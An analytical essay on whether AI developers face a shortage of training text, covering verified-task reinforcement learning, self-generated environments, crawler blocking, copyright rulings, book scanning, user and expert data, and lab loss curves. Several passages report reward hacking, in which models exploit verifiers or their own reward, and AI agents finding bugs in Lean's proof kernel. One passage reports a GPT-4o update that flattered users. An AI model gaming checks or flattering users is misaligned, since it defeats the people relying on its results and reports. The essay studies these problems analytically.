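At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. Still, AlphaProof is a clear case of a model enlarging a very small supply of data, and a weaker language model could hardly have translated the training problems.

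### Questions without worked solutions

Most checked training uses ordinary language and checks only the final answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without showing it any worked solutions during checked training. At each of 10,400 steps, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. A program rewarded correct answers in the right format. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

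DeepSeek's reasoning dataset required little human text. It contained 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming tasks, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The mathematics questions averaged 122 tokens each, or about 3 million tokens in total.

The starting model, however, had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues think the mathematics and code in that text allowed the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. The checked questions replaced human-written solutions, but not the text that had taught the model to write and calculate.

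Accepted attempts can also become ordinary training text. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek selected the best of a model's outputs in a later stage and mixed them with non-reasoning material. It used the resulting set of about 800,000 examples to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1, the final model.

### Tasks that models set for themselves

A fixed set of questions stops being useful once the model can answer all of them. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model write new questions as it trained. It proposed short programs with inputs, and a computer ran them to find the outputs. The model then had to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write the program from example inputs and outputs.

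The model's reward for proposing a task depended on how often it could solve the task itself. A task it always or never solved earned no reward. Otherwise the reward was one minus the success rate, so a task it solved once in ten attempts earned 0.9. This pushed the model to propose tasks it could solve only occasionally.

Training only on these programming puzzles raised the average mathematics score of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Stronger starting models gained more. Across mathematics and programming, the gain was 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. Three sizes from one family are weak evidence, but the pattern is what a feedback loop would require. The "zero data" in the paper's title applies only to this last stage of training, since the models had already learned to program from human code.

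Later work found that such loops often stall. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that they collapse by default unless developers control which tasks enter training and tie the rewards to something outside the model. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a finding that some long runs level off because the model that writes the problems learns to exploit its own reward.

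### Building environments automatically

Models learn little from puzzles of a few lines that would help them do work that takes a programmer days. To train models on longer tasks, developers need environments with files, tools and tests. They have paid experts to build many of these environments, but in 2026 several teams had models build them instead.

*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes RepoFactory, a pipeline that turns public Python projects into tasks. A model, Qwen3.8-Max, writes a description of each project, and an agent has to rebuild the whole project from it without seeing the original code. The original project's tests score the result. Before accepting a task, the pipeline checks that the original code gets full marks and that an empty workspace gets none.

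Of 500 randomly chosen projects, 169 produced a valid environment on the first try, and 347 did after the building model read the error reports and made up to three repairs. The pipeline also revises valid tasks to make them larger and more interdependent in their parts. The team made 10,159 environments, each requiring a model to reproduce code, with a median of 4,200 lines.

The team then had Qwen3.8-Max attempt each environment five times and trained a smaller model on the better attempts. The smaller model's score on a test of rebuilding projects rose from 23.8% to 46.4%. Without the repairs and revisions, it reached 41.3%. Its scores on four other tests, which covered fixing existing software and working in a command line, rose by between 1.3 and 6.8 points.

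Part of this gain comes from imitating the teacher, Qwen3.8-Max, which scores 55.9% on the main test. The student came closer to that score but did not pass it. The environments mattered too, because training on six other collections of programming tasks, with the same teacher and slightly more examples, gave scores of at most 25.2%. Only 5,577 of the environments yielded an attempt worth keeping, and a stronger teacher would presumably solve more of them.

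Other teams use similar safeguards. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a task enters training only if its reference solution passes the generated tests. In *SETA* (2026), when every attempt at a task fails, another model reads the logs and judges whether the task is hard or broken. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) describes work that extends the idea to game levels and simulated worlds for robots and other embodied agents.

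RepoFactory and SETA both start from human work, namely working software and solved problems. Like human text, this supply is finite, though a single project can yield many tasks. Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, so models and experts may also be able to set tasks whose solutions are better than the best data anyone could draw from human experts and their work (the human-quality ceiling).

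### The mathematics of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an internal model, on 372 open problems in mathematics. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Around 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A month later, an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean appeared. Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that mathematicians rushed to run it through an independent checker.

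Nobody had written these proofs before, so the model could not have copied them from its training text. They settle one question in the dispute over synthetic data by showing that a model can produce correct and important material that human text does not contain, at least where its correctness can be proved.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that machine checking catches mistakes, since three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six. Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the problem a mathematician had in mind. A mismatch matters less for training than for mathematics, because a proof of a slightly different statement is still correct.

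Proofs like these help with a shortage of high-quality text, but they add almost nothing to the total supply. If the manuscripts in the release average 50 pages of 1,000 tokens each, they hold 36 million tokens, about a millionth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computation cost $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed problems cost as much as the solved ones, the whole effort cost between $0.4 million and $4 million, and a trillion tokens of such papers would cost at least $11 billion. The model's reasoning for each result was much longer than the paper, perhaps 1 million to 20 million tokens, though much of it probably led nowhere.

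OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, does not mention training later models on the proofs, so it is unclear whether they are already training data. Outsiders can train on the published papers. But OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so only OpenAI has the full record of attempts, including the failed ones, which can be used for reinforcement learning.

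### Checks that models can fool

A final answer can be right when the reasoning is wrong. A random guess at the remainder after dividing by 13 is correct one time in 13. DeepSeek's science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a random guess passed at least one time in eight. If a model reasons correctly 10% of the time and otherwise guesses among eight options, fewer than half of its accepted answers come from correct reasoning.

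Training can also make a verifier less reliable. Reinforcement learning favors whatever scores well, so if the verifier accepts some kind of wrong answer, the model will produce more of it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Suppose the model still solves 10% of problems, but the share of wrong answers that pass rises from 1% to 20%. The correct share of accepted answers then falls from 92% to 36%.

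Models are the easiest verifiers to fool, so Guo and colleagues avoided using them for reasoning tasks. They had no alternative for general helpfulness, but they used rewards from models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training risked reward hacking. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends program checks wherever possible, since flattery has no effect on a program. But incomplete tests still pass faulty code.

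Proof checkers are probably the hardest verifiers to fool, but even they have had flaws. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that AI agents are very good at finding bugs in such software, including in the kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects Lean proofs. Breitner has not seen an agent exploit these bugs unless told to. Under Breitner's close supervision, Anthropic's Claude models also wrote a new kernel and proved it consistent, and Lean now includes it alongside several others. A proof that passes all of them is very unlikely to depend on a bug in any one.

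### Sparse feedback and slow environments

A model may write 10,000 tokens in attempting a task, but a pass or fail result gives at most one bit of information, and usually less. At a success rate of 1%, the average is 0.08 bits, because failure was nearly certain anyway. At 10% it is 0.47 bits, so a better model gets almost six times as much feedback from each attempt. By comparison, 10,000 tokens of human text at a loss of 1.69 nats per token contain about 24,000 bits, though most of these concern arbitrary choices of wording.

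The result also doesn't show which step was at fault. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that every token in an attempt gets the same credit or blame. In the article for Forethought, Davidson notes that models often take hundreds or thousands of steps before they receive any reward. Rewarding intermediate steps could supply much more data per task. Davidson expects this to be a large one-time gain.

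Running the checks also takes time. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because each evaluation took too long, and their model improved little on them. For agents that carry out research, *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes running the experiments as the main bottleneck. It proposes having a model predict each experiment's outcome and rewarding the agent based on that prediction. This is faster, but the reward again depends on a fallible model instead of a verifier, and the method needs two separate corrections for the resulting errors.

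### New skills or old ones used more reliably

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checked tasks teaches a model anything new. Several studies reviewed by Zhang and colleagues found that a model without this training catches up with its trained version when both get very many attempts. On that view, the training only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and the original model's knowledge limits the supply of new material.

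To find where the gain arises, Zhang and colleagues let the untrained model write each solution but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' first choices for the next token differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement on AIME. Forcing the untrained model to begin with the word "Alright" alone recovered 35%. However, making the untrained model favor its own most probable solutions brought no consistent gain on these problems, so the trained model's choices did add something.

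Changing a few decisions can greatly raise the chance of solving a problem. Suppose a solution depends on 20 decisions, and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 90%. The chance of getting them all right rises from about one in a million to 12%. For the supply of data, this is as good as a new skill, because no developer would pay for a million attempts at every problem. It could still be called sharpening, because the model could already get each decision right. OpenAI's proofs are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the sharpening view, unless "could already find" includes solutions that would take more attempts than anyone could run.

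Training may also narrow the range of problems for which a model can produce solutions. With 256 attempts per problem, the fully trained model solved 61.4% of the problems at least once, while the mixture of the two models solved 67.5%. A developer who wants solutions to as many problems as possible might do better with the mixture because its output is more varied, though running two models takes more computing resources. Both results come from a small model trained only on mathematics, and longer training on more varied tasks could give different results.

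### Whether the gains reach work that nobody can check

Much of what people want from a model has no reliable check, including good writing, sound advice and judgment about which experiment to run. Checked tasks could still replace some human text on these subjects if the skills models learn from those tasks carried over.

Gains from checked tasks carry over to neighboring subjects. Zhao and colleagues' programming puzzles improved mathematics, and RepoFactory's tasks slightly improved other software work. DeepSeek's training stages give some evidence about more distant subjects. During a stage with only program-checked rewards, the model's AIME score rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, and its score on a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning rose from 74.1% to 83.8%. On two tests of open-ended requests, one score rose from 50.1% to 55.8% and the other fell from 77.0% to 73.2%. Those two scores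 rose sharply, to 87.6% and 92.3%, only in the final stage, when DeepSeek added rewards from models trained to judge answers. Other models also grade these two tests, so some of that increase may come from learning to write the kind of answers that such models rate highly.

Davidson considers generalization from reinforcement learning still fairly limited, and thinks that automating AI research might require training environments for most parts of the work. But in the Sequoia Capital podcast *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the researchers behind an OpenAI model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad describe general methods for tasks that are hard to verify, and say they expect these methods to work far beyond competition mathematics.

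The range of tasks that can be checked also grows as models improve. In 2025, Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of training because they could not reliably check them. By late 2026, models were writing long proofs in Lean, which checks them automatically. Law and history have no equivalent of Lean, and a model that judges work in those fields is limited by its own competence.

### Trading tasks against text

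A laboratory could directly measure how much human text can be replaced by checked tasks. It could train three models with 8 billion parameters on 2, 5 and 15 trillion tokens of human text. This would take about a tenth of the computation used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model would then get reinforcement learning on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million checked tasks in mathematics and programming. If the model trained on the least text caught up when it got more tasks, the tasks would be a substitute for text. Experts should also compare the models' essays, legal arguments and research plans without knowing which model wrote them. If that model caught up only in mathematics, checked tasks would replace text only where checks exist.

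Researchers could settle the dispute over new skills with problems that a starting model fails to solve in 100,000 attempts each, using Lean as the verifier so that guesses can't pass. If the model regularly solved many of them after training on other problems, the sharpening view would be wrong in any sense that matters for data.

OpenAI could run the most informative test, using its own records. It could train two copies of its next model, one with the October proofs and the attempts that led to them and one without, and then give both a new set of open problems in fields those proofs did not cover.

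## Whether publishers, firms and users will supply more data

Programs can check only some of the work people want from models. Developers still want human material for the rest, but much of it is on websites that bar them, or in printed books, private conversations and company records that they may not or cannot use. Better models could help developers get access to this material by bringing in more money and users and giving them more to offer in exchange. They could also lead owners to restrict access, since a publisher loses readers to a chatbot that answers their questions.

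### Websites that bar AI crawlers

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically. Website owners list the pages that crawlers may download in a file called robots.txt, which can set different rules for different crawlers. The file is not legally enforceable, but all the major search engines respect it.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) traced the robots.txt files of about 14,000 web domains back to 2016. These domains supplied three public training datasets. In mid-2023, about 1% of the datasets' tokens came from sites that completely barred at least one AI organization's crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and among the news sites in that group, from 3% to nearly 45%. Many site owners also restrict crawling in their terms of service, though most crawlers ignore these terms.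 Sites with such terms supplied 45% of the tokens in C4, one of the three datasets.

The rise began just after OpenAI and Google gave their AI crawlers names that site owners could block, so some owners may just have been using a new option. But owners blocked some developers more than others. Among the largest sources in C4, sites holding 25.9% of the tokens barred OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic's, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta's. This is consistent with a successful chatbot making owners close their sites, although owners may simply block the names they have heard of.

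Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 2% to 4% of all tokens would become restricted by April 2025. Later surveys count websites instead of tokens, so they can't test that forecast directly. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 13.4% of the 100,000 most popular sites barred GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. Owners of small sites seem to care less. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a survey of 569 start-ups' websites, 82.1% named no AI crawler in robots.txt. Start-ups want publicity, so their sites are probably more open to AI crawlers than most.

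Site owners object less to crawlers that fetch pages for AI search, which may send them visitors, than to crawlers that collect training data. Only three of the 569 start-ups blocked an AI search crawler. In the 2025 survey, 6.0% of sites barred the crawler of Perplexity, an AI search company, and that was less than half the share that barred GPTBot.

### What blocking costs a developer

These restrictions remove little of the total supply. If demand kept growing at its historical rate, losing 7% of usable web text would bring a shortage forward by about a month, and losing 45% would bring it forward by about eight months. Developers also still have the copies of a page they archived before it was blocked. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers voluntarily removed such copies by applying current blocks to older crawls. This removed more tokens in English than in other languages.

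Blocking crawlers harms the quality and coverage of training data more than its quantity. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with and without pages from sites that had opted out by January 2025. Obeying the opt-outs made almost no difference to general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers made models worse at biomedicine. Models this small can't store many rare facts, so larger ones might lose more. Old archives also can't replace this year's news, and news sites are among the most likely to block crawlers.

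### Charging for access

Owners can also charge for access. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, can refuse a crawler's requests, so its customers do not have to rely on the crawler obeying robots.txt. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) reported that from September 15 the company would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) opened a waiting list for a Cloudflare service that lets owners charge for any web page or dataset. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) describes a third scheme, which began testing at the end of September. AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publisher.

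Much of this money seems to be for answering questions rather than training models. Constantin describes payments that publishers receive when their content shapes an AI answer. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*, reports that OpenAI pays for hints about when pages have changed, which help its crawler keep up to date. A publisher can therefore earn money from a good model while refusing to let anyone train on its archive.

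Some sites already license their text for AI training. The 2025 survey of popular sites found that some, particularly news outlets, barred every well-known AI crawler except one, which they allowed because of a licensing agreement. In February 2024 Reuters reported that Google had agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for such a licence. But a licence for text that anyone could once download does not add to the total supply, because it only lets one developer keep access that others lose. Only licences for material that was never on the open web, such as a publisher's unscanned archive, provide new text.

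### What US courts have allowed

Developers need fewer licences if the law lets them train without permission. American courts allow some unlicensed copying as "fair use", particularly when the copier turns the work into something new. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors, Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that companies may train on books they bought legally but may not use pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Another judge ruled for Meta that month in *Kadrey v. Meta*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both decisions depended on the facts of their cases. The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some kinds of training may be fair use and others not.

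Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 books, at about $3,000 each before costs and fees. By April 2026, owners had filed claims for 91.3% of the books. Owners gave up only their claims about Anthropic's past copying and can still sue over its models' output and anything the company has done since August 25, 2025, so the settlement does not license future training. The deal sets no precedent, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes, and objectors have filed several appeals, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

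The first US appeals court ruling on AI training went against the developer. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit rejected Ross's fair use defense, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross's product competed directly with Westlaw and did not generate text. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", as Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports. Even so, copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

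According to the law firm FKKS, one thing the judge counted against Ross in the lower court's 2025 ruling was harm to Thomson Reuters' opportunities to license its data. If other courts agree, a growing licensing market would weaken the case for training without a licence, because owners could point to lost sales. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, found that as of November 5 American courts had not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work.

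### Buying and scanning books

Alsup's distinction between bought and pirated books left developers a legal way to get text that is not online. Landymore (2026), in *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books*, explains that American law generally lets people do what they like with books they own, and that Alsup found Anthropic's scanning to be fair use because the company converted its copies instead of distributing new ones. Anthropic had bought used books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Goldin (2026), in *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This*, quotes a planning document from the court filings in which Anthropic described an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world".

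By July 2026 there was a market in scanned books for AI developers. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) summarizes a 404 Media investigation into ISBNdb, a book-database company that offers scans of 1,000 to 1 million books at a time. ISBNdb promotes books printed before 2022 because they are free of machine-written text. One bookseller's weekly sales had risen from about 20 books to hundreds since April, and the buyers didn't seem to care about price.

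*Cut Apart for AI Training* (SmarterArticles, 2026) found almost no verifiable evidence for reports that AI companies were destroying the last copies of rare books. One documented request to an antiquarian dealer in the Netherlands listed 3,001 titles. Most were academic books from 2020 and 2021, which could help fill gaps in specialist knowledge.

Books add much less text. A million books of 100,000 words each contain 100 billion words, or about 125 billion tokens at 0.8 words per token. That is 1/800 of the roughly 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web, enough to delay a shortage by half a day. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million different books. At the same length, they would hold 16 trillion tokens and delay a shortage by about two months. Books add more if a developer trains on them repeatedly. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, 16 passes over a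 million books are equivalent to about 1.3 trillion fresh tokens, though very large models may benefit less.

Used books are also cheap to buy and scan. A trillion tokens would take 8 million books, which would cost $80 million at $10 a book, if that were the price of buying and scanning each one. At the $3,000 a book that Anthropic agreed to pay in the settlement, they would cost $24 billion. The settlement is a poor guide to the price of a licence, because it compensated authors for piracy and covered only some of the books Anthropic had downloaded. But it shows how much developers save if other courts also uphold the right to scan a bought copy.

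Better models help developers get more data from publishers, firms and users mostly by increasing the revenue developers can spend on it. Small models can already read clean scans, and any well-funded company can buy the same books.

### Conversations with users

A popular chatbot collects new human writing every day. If 500 million people each typed 100 words a day into one, they would write about 23 trillion tokens a year, more than two-thirds of the amount used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Much of it would be short, repetitive or too private to use, but it would also include requests and corrections that nobody posts on the web.

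Developers have changed their terms to train on more user data. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on consumers' chats and coding sessions unless they opted out, and would keep that data for up to five years. OpenAI already trained on consumer conversations by default. Anthropic's change did not apply to business customers, whose conversations probably contain more expert work.

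Supporters of a feedback loop argue that releasing the most capable model gives its developer an advantage. People with the hardest problems use the best model they can get, so the developer learns about harder problems than a competitor that keeps its best model private.

Some practitioners report that user data has always been less useful than expected. A conversation seldom shows whether the answer was right. A user who stops replying may have solved the problem or given up. When the model fails at a hard task, the developer gets an example of failure but no correct solution to train on. Ratings can also mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the flattery.

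User data could become more valuable if better models can work out from a long conversation what went wrong. But a model that can set itself hard problems and check the answers needs fewer problems from users. Hard questions from users would then matter most in subjects where answers can't be reliably checked, which is also where such questions are hardest to learn from.

### Paying experts

Developers can help fill gaps in their training data by paying people to produce the missing material. In the Forethought article, Davidson cites reports that OpenAI's "Project Mercury" hired over 100 former investment bankers, at about $150 an hour, to build financial models as demonstrations.

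The business of supplying expert data has grown quickly. Mercor, which connects AI developers with experts, reportedly reached annualized revenue of about $2 billion by mid-2026, roughly twice the figure reported for Surge AI. Davidson warns that such figures considerably overstate what leading labs spend on top experts, because they include the companies' margins, work by non-experts, and sales to other customers. They are better evidence of where the field is heading than of how much expert data goes into a model.

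Experts could not write enough text to replace the web. At 40 words a minute and $150 an hour, Mercor's entire $2 billion would buy about 40 billion tokens, roughly 1/800 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set. But counting tokens understates the value of experts' work, because a model can train on a single expert-built environment through thousands of attempts.

Better models bring in revenue to hire more experts to produce training data, but they also reduce the number of people whose work can still improve them. Data companies have already moved from ordinary contractors to people with professional credentials. As models approach the best human work in a field, each useful demonstration is likely to cost more.

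### Whether firms will sell their records

Companies hold the most detailed records of skilled work, such as drafts, designs, messages and the decisions that followed from them. Most now keep these from AI developers, because the records are often a firm's advantage over its competitors and a model trained on them could give that advantage to everyone. According to Forethought, the most successful sales pitch to business customers is a promise never to train on their data.

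Davidson expects firms to become willing to sell their data once AI is far more capable. A model trained on one firm's records could then create much more value across the economy than the firm could earn by keeping them. A developer could therefore pay the firm more than its expected future profits, perhaps in the developer's own shares, and still gain. On this account, firms refuse now because current models can't do enough with the data to justify such a price.

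Davidson is more convinced by a second argument, that the developer could train a separate copy of the model on the firm's records and let only that firm use it. The firm would keep its advantage, now partly in the form of a model. But a model trained on one firm's records learns more slowly than one trained on a whole industry's, and the developer can't use those records to improve its general models. Exclusive deals would therefore automate work inside firms without adding much to the common supply of training data.

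The counter-case is that trades can fail even when everyone could gain. Firms may overvalue their records, or exaggerate their value to get a better price. Executives may prefer to go on running a business. Davidson also describes an industry in which three sandwich companies, selling bread, butter and cheese, each earn $1 a year:

| Companies that sell their records | Industry profit | Who gets it |
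|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | $1 each |
| Two | $5 | $4 to the company that held out, $1 shared by the two sellers |
| All three | $9 | At least one company gets $3 or less |

No two companies want to sell without the third, because their combined payoff would fall from $2 to $1. If all three agree to sell, a company that gets $3 or less would do better by holding out for $4. They could all gain by splitting the $9 equally, but only if none can break the agreement. Davidson is not sure how realistic the example is.

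Ross's dispute with Thomson Reuters shows that data owners sometimes refuse to sell. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* reports that Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence before Ross obtained the material through another company. This is only one case, and Ross was a small rival with little to offer, whereas Davidson's argument concerns a developer that could pay more than Westlaw would ever earn. Employees who fear for their jobs, distrust of AI companies and rules on customer data could also delay sales. Davidson thinks competition will overcome most of these obstacles, since firms that refuse AI would struggle against the first in their industry to adopt it.

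If firms cooperated, data could accumulate quickly. In Davidson's example, 1,000 people in the same job who recorded their work for four months would provide over 300 years of experience.

### China's shortage of Chinese text

The supply of text varies widely by language. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites figures that put Chinese at 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. If Chinese had the same share of the web's 100 trillion usable tokens, it would supply only about 1.3 trillion. Alibaba and DeepSeek have trained models on well over 30 trillion tokens, so they have presumably relied heavily on other languages, code and synthetic text. Their models can learn mathematics from English pages, but not much about local subjects such as a Chinese county's hospitals.

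The Chinese share of the web understates how much Chinese people write, because much of their writing is inside apps. The messaging service WeChat and the video service Douyin do not share data with outside developers, and Chinese publishers have begun to ban AI training on their content. Tencent, which owns WeChat, and ByteDance, which owns Douyin, develop their own AI models, so they have good reason to keep the data from rivals. Better models may therefore make such platforms more closed.

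In June 2026 China's National Data Administration published a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028. It covers manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving vehicles and robots. The data from these fields are mostly records of work rather than ordinary prose, so the plan addresses the range of training data more than the amount. A government may be able to bring together firms that would each hold out in a private negotiation. But they may not contribute their most valuable records, since a firm can comply with such a plan by handing over data it doesn't need.

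### Tracking where the data comes from

Developers could settle much of this by reporting, for each new model, how many training tokens came from open websites, licences, bought books, users, experts and other companies, and what each source cost. The reports should separate text that the developer could never use before from text it had once downloaded for free. An outside auditor could check the totals without publishing the material. If, over several generations of models, new sources grew faster than website owners closed old ones, the available supply would be growing overall.

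Researchers could test whether better models help developers obtain data, or whether only money does, by comparing the prices that data owners accept from stronger and weaker developers. If a hospital group sold its records to the developer of the best model for less than a rival had offered, the model's quality would be part of the reason. If owners sold to the highest bidder, a weaker lab could obtain the same data with enough money from investors.

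A developer could test how useful user data is by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computation, one on a year of conversations from users who had consented and the other on automatically checked tasks. Experts who don't know which copy is which should then grade both on new problems, because users would favor flattering answers.

Davidson's prediction about firms needs a longer test. Researchers could follow a few competitive industries and track which firms sell their records, at what price, and whether the developer may use them in its general models. Rising prices and fewer refusals as models improve would support the prediction. If prices rose but firms still agreed only to exclusive deals, the records would remain unavailable for general training.

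## What the labs' loss records show about a data shortage

Leading labs rarely report where their training text comes from, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a record of their models' loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Loss is still falling at both labs, and at OpenAI it has fallen much faster since early 2026. If a lack of text were holding pretraining back, loss should be leveling off.

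### How quickly a shortage would show

Suppose a developer's computation keeps growing fivefold a year but its supply of text stops growing, so it puts all the new computation into larger models. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, the part of the loss that training can remove would fall by 19% in the first year, compared with 22% if text were unlimited. It would fall by another 11% of its original amount in the second year instead of 17%, and by another 6% in the third instead of 13%.

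A shortage that began in 2026 would therefore barely show in the loss records by the end of that year. If one had begun in 2023, larger models could by now reduce the loss only a little further.

### OpenAI's record

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published loss values for 13 OpenAI base models, which are models that have only been pretrained. OpenAI measured them all on the same code from its own codebase, and had kept that code out of training. The values below, from 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), cover most of these models and one that OpenAI has not released.

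| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 0.986 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.893 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.888 |
| GPT-5.4 | February 2026 | 0.871 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.848 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.828 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.783 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
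| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

Loss fell by 0.127 in the 11 months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, more than in the previous 45 months. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 released models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The steeper line is based on about five models from a nine-month period, so its slope is uncertain. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

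### Anthropic's record

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which evaluates loss as a basis for limits on AI development. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the values. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and three Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025 all had 0.279. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, has a loss of 0.237, and an unreleased model from November has 0.225.

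Anthropic's curve bends much less than OpenAI's. Loss fell by about 0.025 a year from the last of those Sonnets to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model. Techkoll reports that METR also finds the acceleration less clear at Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

Each lab tests on its own code, so only the slopes can be compared, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Anthropic's lower numbers therefore do not mean that its models predict better. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) adds that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. The extra splitting also shrinks every difference between models, so even the slopes can be compared only roughly.

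### More computation after a delay

OpenAI may have been catching up on postponed work. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that many people believe OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then quickly did several larger runs with computing power it already had. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, which fits the five or six months gw allows between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

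If this explanation is right, the fast decline should end once OpenAI has caught up, and the loss curve of a lab that never stalled shouldn't bend this way. Anthropic's straighter curve is consistent with this. Whether OpenAI has caught up depends on how fast its loss was expected to fall. If loss had kept falling as fast as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it would now be about 0.65, and OpenAI would still be behind. At METR's slower rate of 0.022 a year, it would be about 0.87, and OpenAI would be far ahead.

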